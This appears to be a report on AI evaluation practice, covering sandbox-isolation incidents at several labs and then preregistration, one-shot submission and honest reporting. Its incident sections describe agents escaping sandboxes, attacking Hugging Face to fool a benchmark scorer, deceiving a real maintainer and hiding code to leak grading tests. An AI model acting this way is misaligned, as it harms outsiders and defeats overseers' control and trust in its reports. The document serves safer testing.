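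Anthropic's first report described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later assessment was more critical of the models. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly stated this in its written reasoning about 1% of the time. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a model to notice that something is wrong with the environment and stop. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

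### OpenAI: an environment that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. It planned to run each agent in its own container, cut off from the internet and the other agents. The agents could install software through an internal package service, so they did not need to contact public sites. The service had unknown flaws and became the agents' main way out, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

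METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but agents could still reach the internet through a service they were permitted to use. A check before the run would have had to cover every service the agents were permitted to use and what each one could reach.

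OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, and traced signs of this to the agents' runs. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. Blocking known routes does not establish that there are no others, so after a failure the environment needs a fresh test before anyone uses it again.

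METR's review is valuable because its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked inside OpenAI and took no payment. It was also narrow. OpenAI set its dates and could redact it, and the reviewers had six days on site. They had so much material that AI agents did much of the analysis, though METR says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR's work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent reports.

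### AISI: a scope that was too wide

When AISI opened the internet connection for its July evaluation, it had not expected agents to use it against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the models, since most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

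None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. An inspector comparing the environment with the plan would have found the internet connection open, as the plan required. But the plan gave the agents far more access than they needed to download tools, and it left the limits unstated. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's technical report as saying that agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.

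AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It should have reassessed the risk before using an old test on a stronger model. If AISI had limited its permission for internet access to the models it had in mind at the time, that permission would not have covered Mythos 5.

All three incidents also involved faulty prompts or tasks. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt only partly explains the misbehaviour.

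### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows. Ordinary customers of its protected models are exempt. Anthropic singled out cyber evaluations because they reward a model for persisting and working round obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. The company conceded that before July it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment.

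#### Isolation, checked every time

By default, a cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the interface that serves the model. If evaluators must request any further access, someone has to consider whether the test needs it, which nobody has to do when access is open by default, as it was at AISI.

Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation, because it may have changed since the last one or never have matched the plan. When Anthropic scanned its recent evaluations after the incidents, it found various errors in its sandboxes that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandboxes. A developer can automate much of the verification. A script on each machine, including the targets, could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it gets an answer.

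Such a script would probably have caught the fault in Irregular's environment, but it would not have caught the one in OpenAI's, where a direct attempt to reach the internet failed as intended and the weakness was in software that everyone trusted.

#### Letting the model attack the sandbox first

To find such weaknesses, Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model under test probe its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration for flaws and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People watch it closely. The sandbox has no internet connection during this trial and should ideally sit inside a second sandbox, so that a model that escapes the first is still inside the second.

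The model under test is a good choice of attacker because an older model, or a human expert with only a few hours, may miss a flaw that the new model can find. Anthropic also recommends testing at length. Suppose a flaw gives a model a one in 1,000 chance of escaping per run. Twenty trial attempts would have about a 2% chance of revealing it, but over 2,000 real runs the chance of at least one escape is about 86%.

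Even a long trial may miss a way out of the test environment, because a model asked to find one may search differently from a model that needs one to finish a task. OpenAI's agents also combined their discoveries over several days, which they could not do in a trial that runs one agent at a time. If the evaluation will run a thousand agents in parallel, part of the trial should too.

#### Tasks that can be solved

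Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because an agent that can't complete a task as intended will often look for another way. OpenAI's figures support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Impossibility may not explain the whole difference, since OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

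A task can also become impossible partway through. In Anthropic's third incident, the environment automatically shut down the target after 24 hours, while the model was still working. In the fourth, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into an outsider's system.

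Giving the model a working way to exit is a simple precaution. Anthropic replayed the third incident with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model found its target gone, it always gave up within four turns. In replays that started later, when the model was already reasoning about whether the internet it had found was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Evaluators should therefore test the exit command before the run and describe it in the first prompt.

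Proving that a task is solvable can be difficult. METR points out that it is not always easy to tell whether a software vulnerability can be exploited. A task that every model so far has failed may still be solvable, so if OpenAI deleted all 198 unsolved tasks, it might lose the ones it needs to measure its next model. A reasonable compromise would be to require each task's author to supply a worked solution, and to run tasks without one only under the strictest isolation.

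Isolating the test environment can make a task impossible. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It worked on the problem for a long time and eventually tried to get online. Evaluators should therefore restrict the network first, then check that the task is solvable in the exact configuration the run will use.

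#### Scope written as instructions

Every prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope and which are not. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies even if a configuration error leaves the connection open. The claim would then be false, and a model that believed it might mistake a real company for part of the simulation.

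In Anthropic's experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript, a written reminder of the permitted scope often stopped the model, but less often after it had taken more turns. Researchers replayed the run from points near its harmful actions and added a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when it read the message immediately before acting, 55% when it had taken one turn since, and 40% after three turns.

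The runs in the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and could involve around 2,000 actions, so by the end, a limit stated in the opening prompt is far back in the context. The harness can also repeat the scope at regular intervals, which adds little overhead. The replays may understate the value of a limit in the opening prompt, because they began when the model was already moving towards harm, and a clear limit at the start might have prevented that.

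A written scope does not prevent a model from acting outside it. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the system prompt and harness of its public products. That system prompt encourages models to stay within bounds, but OpenAI also changed the harness, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the prompt's wording.

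### When a run may use the live internet

Anthropic allows for exceptions to isolation. If an evaluation of a pre-release model needs the internet, the company will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Making permission depend on monitoring is sensible for actions that develop slowly, but monitoring can't undo the effect of a message once a stranger has read it.

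OpenAI's technical report sets stricter rules for research workloads. Technical controls bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. If these workloads need web material, they may get it only from a service that supplies stored copies. Other research workloads may have that service fetch live pages, but only case by case. High-risk code must run behind two independent sets of network controls, in a virtual machine that isolates it more strongly from the host computer. OpenAI also wants to prevent workloads from changing their own network limits.

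OpenAI goes further for frontier training, where it allows no live internet access for now. This restriction is easier to apply to training than to capability evaluations, because training tasks are easier to replace. A training task only has to teach something useful, so the developer can replace it with another that works offline.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test, and is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, like those it already had in its other evaluations. Agents in the July test needed internet access to download tools, which AISI could have supplied from an internal copy. But OpenAI's package service was such a copy, and agents escaped through it. An internal copy has to be read-only, with separate credentials for each agent and no outside connection. OpenAI removed its package service from the research environment after the incident.

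### Permission from the owner of the target

For decades, companies have hired penetration testers to break into their computers, and the practice has well-established rules for permission. Before the test, the tester and the client sign a document called the *rules of engagement*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) includes a template for one. The template covers the systems to be tested and those that are off limits, the permitted techniques, the schedule, the handling of any data the testers find, and the people to contact if something goes wrong. The testers can then act within these limits without asking again.

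The client can give permission only for systems it controls. If another company hosts the client's website or handles its payroll, the tester may need that company's agreement too. Testing without permission may be a crime under laws such as the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

It matters who gives permission for a test. In 2019, two security testers set off an alarm at a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa. The state court administration had hired their company to test the security of several courthouses, and they were carrying a letter of authorisation. The sheriff arrested them because the county owned the building and, in his view, the state had no right to authorise a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

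An AI evaluation in a closed range needs no outside permission, because the evaluator owns every target. An agent with live internet access can reach systems whose owners have not agreed to the test. AISI could approve its own experiment, but it could not consent on behalf of GitHub, where much of the activity took place, or the maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive. GitHub later confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. An approval for a run with live access should list the outside systems the agent may access and, for each, attach the owner's permission or cite published terms that allow the activity. Some companies already publish such terms for researchers who look for vulnerabilities in their products.

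A list like this would also help the model. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but usually assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic replayed the attack, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing an established business made almost no difference. When the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%, and most of that was only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access stopped the model completely. Evidence about permission therefore affected this model's behaviour much more than evidence that the target was real. Mythos 5 gave less reason for confidence because it kept insisting that its targets were simulated.

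Rules of engagement also rely on the tester's judgement. A human tester who discovers that a target may belong to someone else can phone the client, and risks prosecution and damage to their career by continuing. The agents in these incidents had nobody to ask. Evaluators could let an agent pause and ask a named person, but they should expect some agents not to do so. An AI agent therefore needs tighter technical limits than a human tester with the same written scope.

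### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation takes time and staff. After the July incident, OpenAI fairly quickly let models execute code again in a limited, more secure way, but its review of individual workloads took longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that a two-week pause in some RL training gave the company time to harden its environments and attack them to find weaknesses. At Anthropic, a security programme that began in April, before the incidents came to light, took about 150 product engineers away from their usual work.

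Some of the delayed work was safety research, which needs the same models and tools as other research. If researchers can't test a new model for dangerous behaviour, the company may know less about it when deciding whether to release it. Help Net Security reports that a significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments in August, and that OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. This order makes sense. A developer can reduce the harm from delay and keep the isolation just as strong if it spends more on secure environments and gives the first places to research that could prevent accidents.

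Lost realism is harder to recover. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test could not establish whether they would have done the same to a real company. A closed environment protects outsiders, but a model may sometimes behave badly in it because it has correctly worked out that nobody can get hurt.

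AISI's open test produced evidence of this kind. Its agents set out to deceive real people without being prompted to, which AISI had never seen so clearly before and might not have seen in a sealed range. But the test put strangers at risk without their consent, and in several cases only their caution prevented harm. Even a valuable finding does not justify exposing people outside the experiment to that risk.

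An evaluator can recover some of the realism by involving people who consent. To test whether an agent will deceive a software maintainer, the evaluator could set up a private copy of an open-source project and pay experienced maintainers to review contributions over several weeks, without telling them which ones come from the agent. The maintainers would be more suspicious than usual, so the test would probably understate how often deception succeeds, but it would still measure how often the agent tries. Because the maintainers would be human subjects, a university would need to send the study to its ethics board before running it.

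## One submission under rules fixed in advance

A team with the right checkpoint and a sound test environment can still publish a misleading result by running the test several times and reporting the run it likes best. *One-shot submission* prevents this. The team sends the approved run to the model once, and the result stands unless an exception written down beforehand applies. The team also may not change the scoring after seeing the outputs or report only the best of several variants, and a different harness counts as a different variant.

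None of the developers' procedures described so far contains such a rule. Clinical trials offer a precedent, as do machine-learning competitions, many of which limit how often a team may enter. Some organisations that test AI models already apply parts of the rule.

One submission may contain many attempts. The security team testing whether a checkpoint can break into a simulated company network should submit a single run of, say, 200 attempts, because a model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The team could also count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, which makes sense if a real attacker could try ten times. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Either the 10% or the 65% is a fair measure, provided the team chose it before seeing the results and says which one it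 is.

### What repeated runs do to a result

Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Suppose a team runs ten independent tests of whether a new training method makes a model more honest, and the method does nothing. The team has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and someone who reads only about that test can't tell it from a real discovery.

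Choosing among scores has a similar effect. If a model has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, its score will vary from run to run with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best of ten independent runs should score about 60 + 1.54 × 4.9 = 67.5%, even though the model is no more capable. A developer that wanted to show its model lacked a dangerous skill could instead report the worst run, which should score about 52.5%.

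If the model always solved the same 60 tasks and always failed the other 40, every run would score 60% and picking the best run would add nothing. Most models fall between these cases, so picking the best of ten identical runs should add at most about 7.5 points.

Ten runs are better than one if the team reports them all. Together they contain 1,000 attempts, and the standard error of the pooled score is about 1.5 points. A one-shot rule permits all ten runs if the team commits to that number in advance. Stopping early because the score looks good would bring the bias back.

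Repeating a test can't reveal a fault that affects every run. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) describe an automated search for a better harness around a small model trained on ageing research. The improvement held up on a second set of data. Audits later found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question, so repeating the test could not have exposed the fault. Xu and Chen then planted faults in their own tests, and repeats reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

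### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing several unreleased variants on the leaderboard without having to publish every score. They identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

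The researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names to see what a developer could gain. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer that can enter several variants and publish only the best score benefits from that noise.

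The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

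The interval for each identical copy extended about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good models would at first score about 20 points too high on average. That is well below the simulated gains but enough to pass several competitors. The gain would be larger if the variants really differed, but part of it would then reflect a better model. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

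Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. In an earlier reply, which Willison quoted and found disappointing, LMArena's operators stressed that they published only the score of the model a developer released. But the developer could see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

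Meta's entry also raised a problem of model identity, because the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the version available on Hugging Face.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since adopted a one-shot rule for public models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, once testing of a public model begins, nobody can pause or end it, and Arena publishes the score. Developers may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. If they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

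Collecting new votes is a good remedy for a score inflated by luck, because the luck will not usually repeat. It would work better if Arena also discarded the old votes. Singh and colleagues wanted further changes, including a ban on withdrawing any score and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. At the least, Arena could publish how many variants each developer tried, so that readers could judge how much selection might have raised a score.

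### Committing to a plan

In *preregistration*, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Researchers have long had to preregister clinical trials, and the practice spread through psychology and economics after many published findings failed to replicate. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the study whatever it finds. Researchers then have less reason to search for a striking result, and reviewers can correct the design before the study begins.

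Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, although researchers who choose to preregister may also differ from those who don't.

Vaccaro wants preregistration to become standard for behavioural experiments on AI agents. Her example is a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen just before. She varied the model, system prompt, questions, treatment of outliers and other choices, which produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong anchoring and others a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as a robust finding.

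Under her proposed template, researchers have to state the exact model and settings, much as in a binding record, and give the full text of every prompt. They also have to describe how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If another model grades the outputs, they name its version and give its instructions. They label each analysis as a hypothesis test or as exploration, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

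Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search secretly for a desired result. The low cost also lets sceptics try other prompts, but she doubts that reviewers with deadlines will do this systematically. Horton's objection is weaker still for an unreleased checkpoint, because outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

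A dishonest researcher could run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. The registry's date would not reveal this, because it shows only when the researcher submitted the plan. Inside a company, an auditor could use job records, such as those in OpenAI's Control Room, to check whether the team had already run the test it claimed to be planning.

Outside researchers could instead commit to a plan before the model is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that they develop a method on current models, register it with precise criteria for eligible models, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This is meant to reduce *p-hacking*, which is adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant.

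To test the idea, the researchers applied 11 combinations of prompts and settings to two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model judged whether AI had written scientific reviews from 2020, when chatbots capable of writing them were not yet widely available. In the other, it compared food diaries from two consecutive days, the second of which was no lower in calories on average. If a combination produced a false effect on one model, the researchers checked whether it did so on the next. The effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the preregistered part of the study, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

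The diary result is close to what chance would produce. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases, usually 53 out of 100. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. If the answers had been coin tosses, the effect would have disappeared on the next attempt about 69% of the time, compared with the 73% that the researchers observed. The protection may therefore come mostly from making a fresh measurement, which a one-shot run on an existing model also provides.

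Waiting for the next model delayed a study by a median of about ten days in the period examined. The method suits claims about language models in general, but it can't replace a test of a particular checkpoint, because the team running that test needs to know about the model it already has.

### How a hidden test set leaks

A hidden test set is a set of questions that the organiser withholds from developers so that they can't train a model on them or adjust it to them. However, each reported score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a set has 100 yes/no questions and the organiser reports the exact number correct. A developer submits one set of answers, then changes the first answer and submits again. The change in score shows which answer to the first question is right. By repeating this for each question, the developer can learn the whole answer key in about 100 more submissions.

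The same leak happens, more slowly, even when nobody intends to cheat. A team that tests many small changes and keeps those that raise the score will keep some that help only on the test questions. Xu and Chen cite work by Hu and Tang on automated searches that do this. Searches that used 16 questions to choose between changes ended up scoring 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on questions they had not used. With 256 questions, the gap was far smaller.

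An organiser can limit submissions and round the scores to slow the leak of information about the test questions. It can also keep a second set of questions for one final test, so that developers have no earlier scores on that set to adjust to. If the organiser wants to test a successor model, it should add new questions, because even one score may have influenced how the developer built that model.

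Questions can leak as well as answers, because when an outsider tests a closed model through an interface, every question passes through the developer's servers and could be stored there. More submissions would then give the developer more material. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. An evaluator with a hidden test set should get the developer's written agreement not to keep the questions or train on them.

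The model under test may look for the hidden material too. METR (2026) found that, on one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it. An evaluator who allows intermediate submissions therefore needs to check what the model gets back from each one.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a skilled person, in hours, if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

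| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

If METR had chosen a rule after seeing these figures, it could have reported almost any result it wanted. A company trying to impress customers might have preferred 270 hours, and one arguing that its model was below a safety threshold might have preferred 11. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Readers can check part of this because METR had a standard rule and reported the result under it.

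The standard rule did not make the figure reliable. A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one, so counting every shortcut as a failure may understate its ability. Counting shortcuts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

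METR's presentation is a good example of how to report such cases. It gave the alternative results beside the standard one and explained why they differed. A plan for a similar test should also define cheating, describe how the testers will detect it, and set the amount of cheating above which they will report no headline score. Thomas and colleagues set a comparable limit, abandoning any model if more than 50% of its answers were unusable.

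### Attempts and budgets on the Erdős problems

The number of attempts and the spending limit for each also need to be set in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) assembles 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must write their solutions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems and four other models solved none.

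Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI lists the five solutions in a separate table with the number of attempts each took, and calls that table "not a benchmark result". Astra's official score is still 2 out of 68, or 3%.

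The detailed results suggest that luck was not the main reason for the difference. Astra solved the original two problems in every attempt (6 of 6 and 4 of 4). It solved the other three in only some attempts, and each of those solutions cost more than $300. More attempts at the original budget might therefore have added nothing. Since Epoch AI changed the budget, the setup and the number of attempts together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

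If Epoch AI had reported 5 out of 68 as the score, it would have compared Astra's many expensive attempts with a single cheap attempt by each rival. But hiding the extra solutions would have been wasteful, because a valid proof interests mathematicians however many attempts it took.

Even a fixed budget can leave room for choice, because a model tested before its release, as Astra was by Epoch AI, may not yet have a public price. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that in such cases the group recalculates the cost once the price is known and counts a solution only if it cost $300 or less. Without such a rule, someone would have to decide whether a solution counted while knowing how the decision would change the score.

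### Fair exceptions

A strict one-shot rule would waste good experiments if it allowed no pilots. The team needs a pilot to confirm that the harness records answers correctly and that the tasks are neither trivial nor impossible. The pilot should use different tasks from the final run, and the team should report how many versions it tried. A pilot on a dangerous checkpoint needs its own approval, since it can do as much damage as the final run.

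The team may also decide in advance how the pilot results will change the plan. Vaccaro gives the example of researchers who plan to lengthen the context if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, and to switch to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. They can then adapt the test without inventing a reason afterwards.

Reruns after a technical failure are fair when the cause, such as a power cut, has nothing to do with the model's performance. Rerunning tasks because the model answered wrongly is unfair because it inflates the score. If the model in the earlier example, with its 60% success rate, got a second attempt at every task it failed, its expected score would rise to 84% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). The plan should therefore specify which signs in the logs indicate a technical failure, and someone who has not seen the score should decide whether they are present. Thomas and colleagues reran each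 unusable answer once with the same settings and dropped it if the second was unusable too.

When an experiment tests an agent, a crash may be part of the result. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable. A team that classed this as an infrastructure failure and started again would have erased evidence of what the model does when it gets stuck. Teams should keep the transcript of every failed run and report the failure even when a rerun is justified.

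If a plan turns out to be wrong, the team should write a dated amendment that describes the change, the reason for it and which outputs they have already seen. If the team has seen none of the relevant outputs, the reviewers can usually approve the new plan as if it were the original. Otherwise the team should report the result under both plans and treat the new analysis as exploratory.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) leaves flawed scoring criteria unchanged in the original file, so readers can see what he first committed to. His software aborts a run if the interface returns a different model identifier from the one in the plan.

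Xu and Chen were stricter with themselves. They froze the rules for each of their four studies before the main runs and published a timestamped cryptographic hash of the plan. In the fourth study they failed to record one promised set of hashes before the first call to the model. They logged the deviation and downgraded every result of that study from a test of their hypotheses to a description. This was reasonable even though the lapse was clerical and probably changed no answers, because authors who could decide for themselves which lapses mattered would be tempted to excuse those that threatened their favourite findings.

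### Research that needs many tries

Researchers discovered some of the most important facts about AI models by trying things out. A rule that allowed only one attempt at everything would prevent much of this work and would especially harm safety research, where people often don't know what they are looking for. If a tester needs a thousand prompts to find one that makes a model help with a biological weapon, the developer should want her to try all thousand.

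One verified escape from a sandbox proves that escape is possible, just as one valid proof settles an Erdős problem, so the number of attempts hardly matters for a finding of this kind. The number becomes essential when someone claims a rate, a comparison or an absence. A model that escaped once in 1,000 attempts poses a different risk from one that escaped once in three, and readers can't tell the two apart if a report describes only the escape.

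Reviewers can approve exploratory runs as a batch, with a fixed checkpoint, scope and maximum number of runs, and let the researchers change prompts and scoring freely within those limits. The researchers log every attempt and label their findings exploratory. If they want to claim that a new safeguard halves the rate of escapes, they first write down the test, then make one submission on tasks they have not used before.

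This takes time and computing power, and the second test may fail to confirm an exciting result. A developer need not do this for every idea its researchers have. It should do so when it will use the claim to help decide whether to remove a safeguard or release a model, because a lucky result could then put other people at risk.

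## Stating in advance what the experiment cannot show

Fixing the rules of a run determines how the team obtains its result, but the team can still overstate what the result means. A *list of unsupported claims*, written before the run, sets out conclusions that the result could not justify. The reviewers approve the list with the rest of the plan and can later compare it with the team's paper and press release.

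The limits of an experiment are easier to state before the run, when nobody knows which exaggeration would be welcome. If the model behaves well, the authors and publicists will want to call it safe, and every caveat will weaken a claim someone wants to publish. Even honest people may then persuade themselves that a limit is too obvious to mention.

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, alongside the model on 3 September. In the overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the alignment chapter, explaining that a test without failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI could have written this before the first test, because it does not depend on the results.

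### Working out what the design leaves untested

The team can list what the experiment cannot show by checking what the design leaves out. Suppose again that a security team plans to have one unreleased checkpoint make 200 attempts to break into a simulated company network that has no defenders. The list has to cover both outcomes, because failed attacks can lead to false reassurance and successful ones to false alarm.

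| Left untested | Unsupported if the attacks fail | Unsupported if the attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Other versions | The released model can't do this | The released model can do this with its safeguards on |
| Other settings | The model can't break into other kinds of network | The model can break into a defended network |
| Stronger attempts to draw out the ability | A skilled attacker with a better harness would also fail | A beginner could get the same result |
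| Real conditions | Real companies are safe from the model | The model would attack a company it knew to be real |
| Rare events | The model never succeeds | The model succeeds reliably |

OpenAI's test of Astra on a web browser shows how a result can mislead. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in the browser and turn them into a working attack. If the test had ended after 24 hours, OpenAI would have recorded a failure. Experts then found that the build Astra had broken lacked some of the official release's protections. OpenAI had to ask Astra to adapt the attack to learn that it could break the official release too, which took another 12 hours. The company describes its capability tests as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more.

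The statement of limits needs a separate entry for comparisons between models. Anthropic points out that when its auditors find different rates of misbehaviour in different models, they may not have found the setup most likely to make each model fail. A team that spends a week searching for one model's weaknesses and a day searching for another's can't use the results to rank the two.

The list can include an expiry date for claims about later versions. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it concluded that, if trends held, further development over the next six months would pose low risk from the threats it had studied. It said it could not rule out a break in those trends.

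Each entry should identify a claim someone might want to make, why the design can't support it, and what evidence would. "Results may not generalise" is true of every experiment, so including it doesn't limit what anyone claims.

### What a clean record can rule out

In the earlier example of a safety case, 300 failed escape attempts could not comfortably rule out an escape rate of 1%. The same reasoning gives an upper bound for any clean record. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without going outside its permitted scope, the 95% upper bound is the violation rate *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

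*(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.*

The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the agent violates its scope in no more than about 1% of runs like these, but not that the agent respects its scope. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 violations in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs can't establish that.

For other numbers of clean runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. To lower the bound to one violation in a million runs, the team would need about three million clean runs. Few evaluations of agents can include that many, so a claim that severe misbehaviour "does not happen" will nearly always belong on the list.

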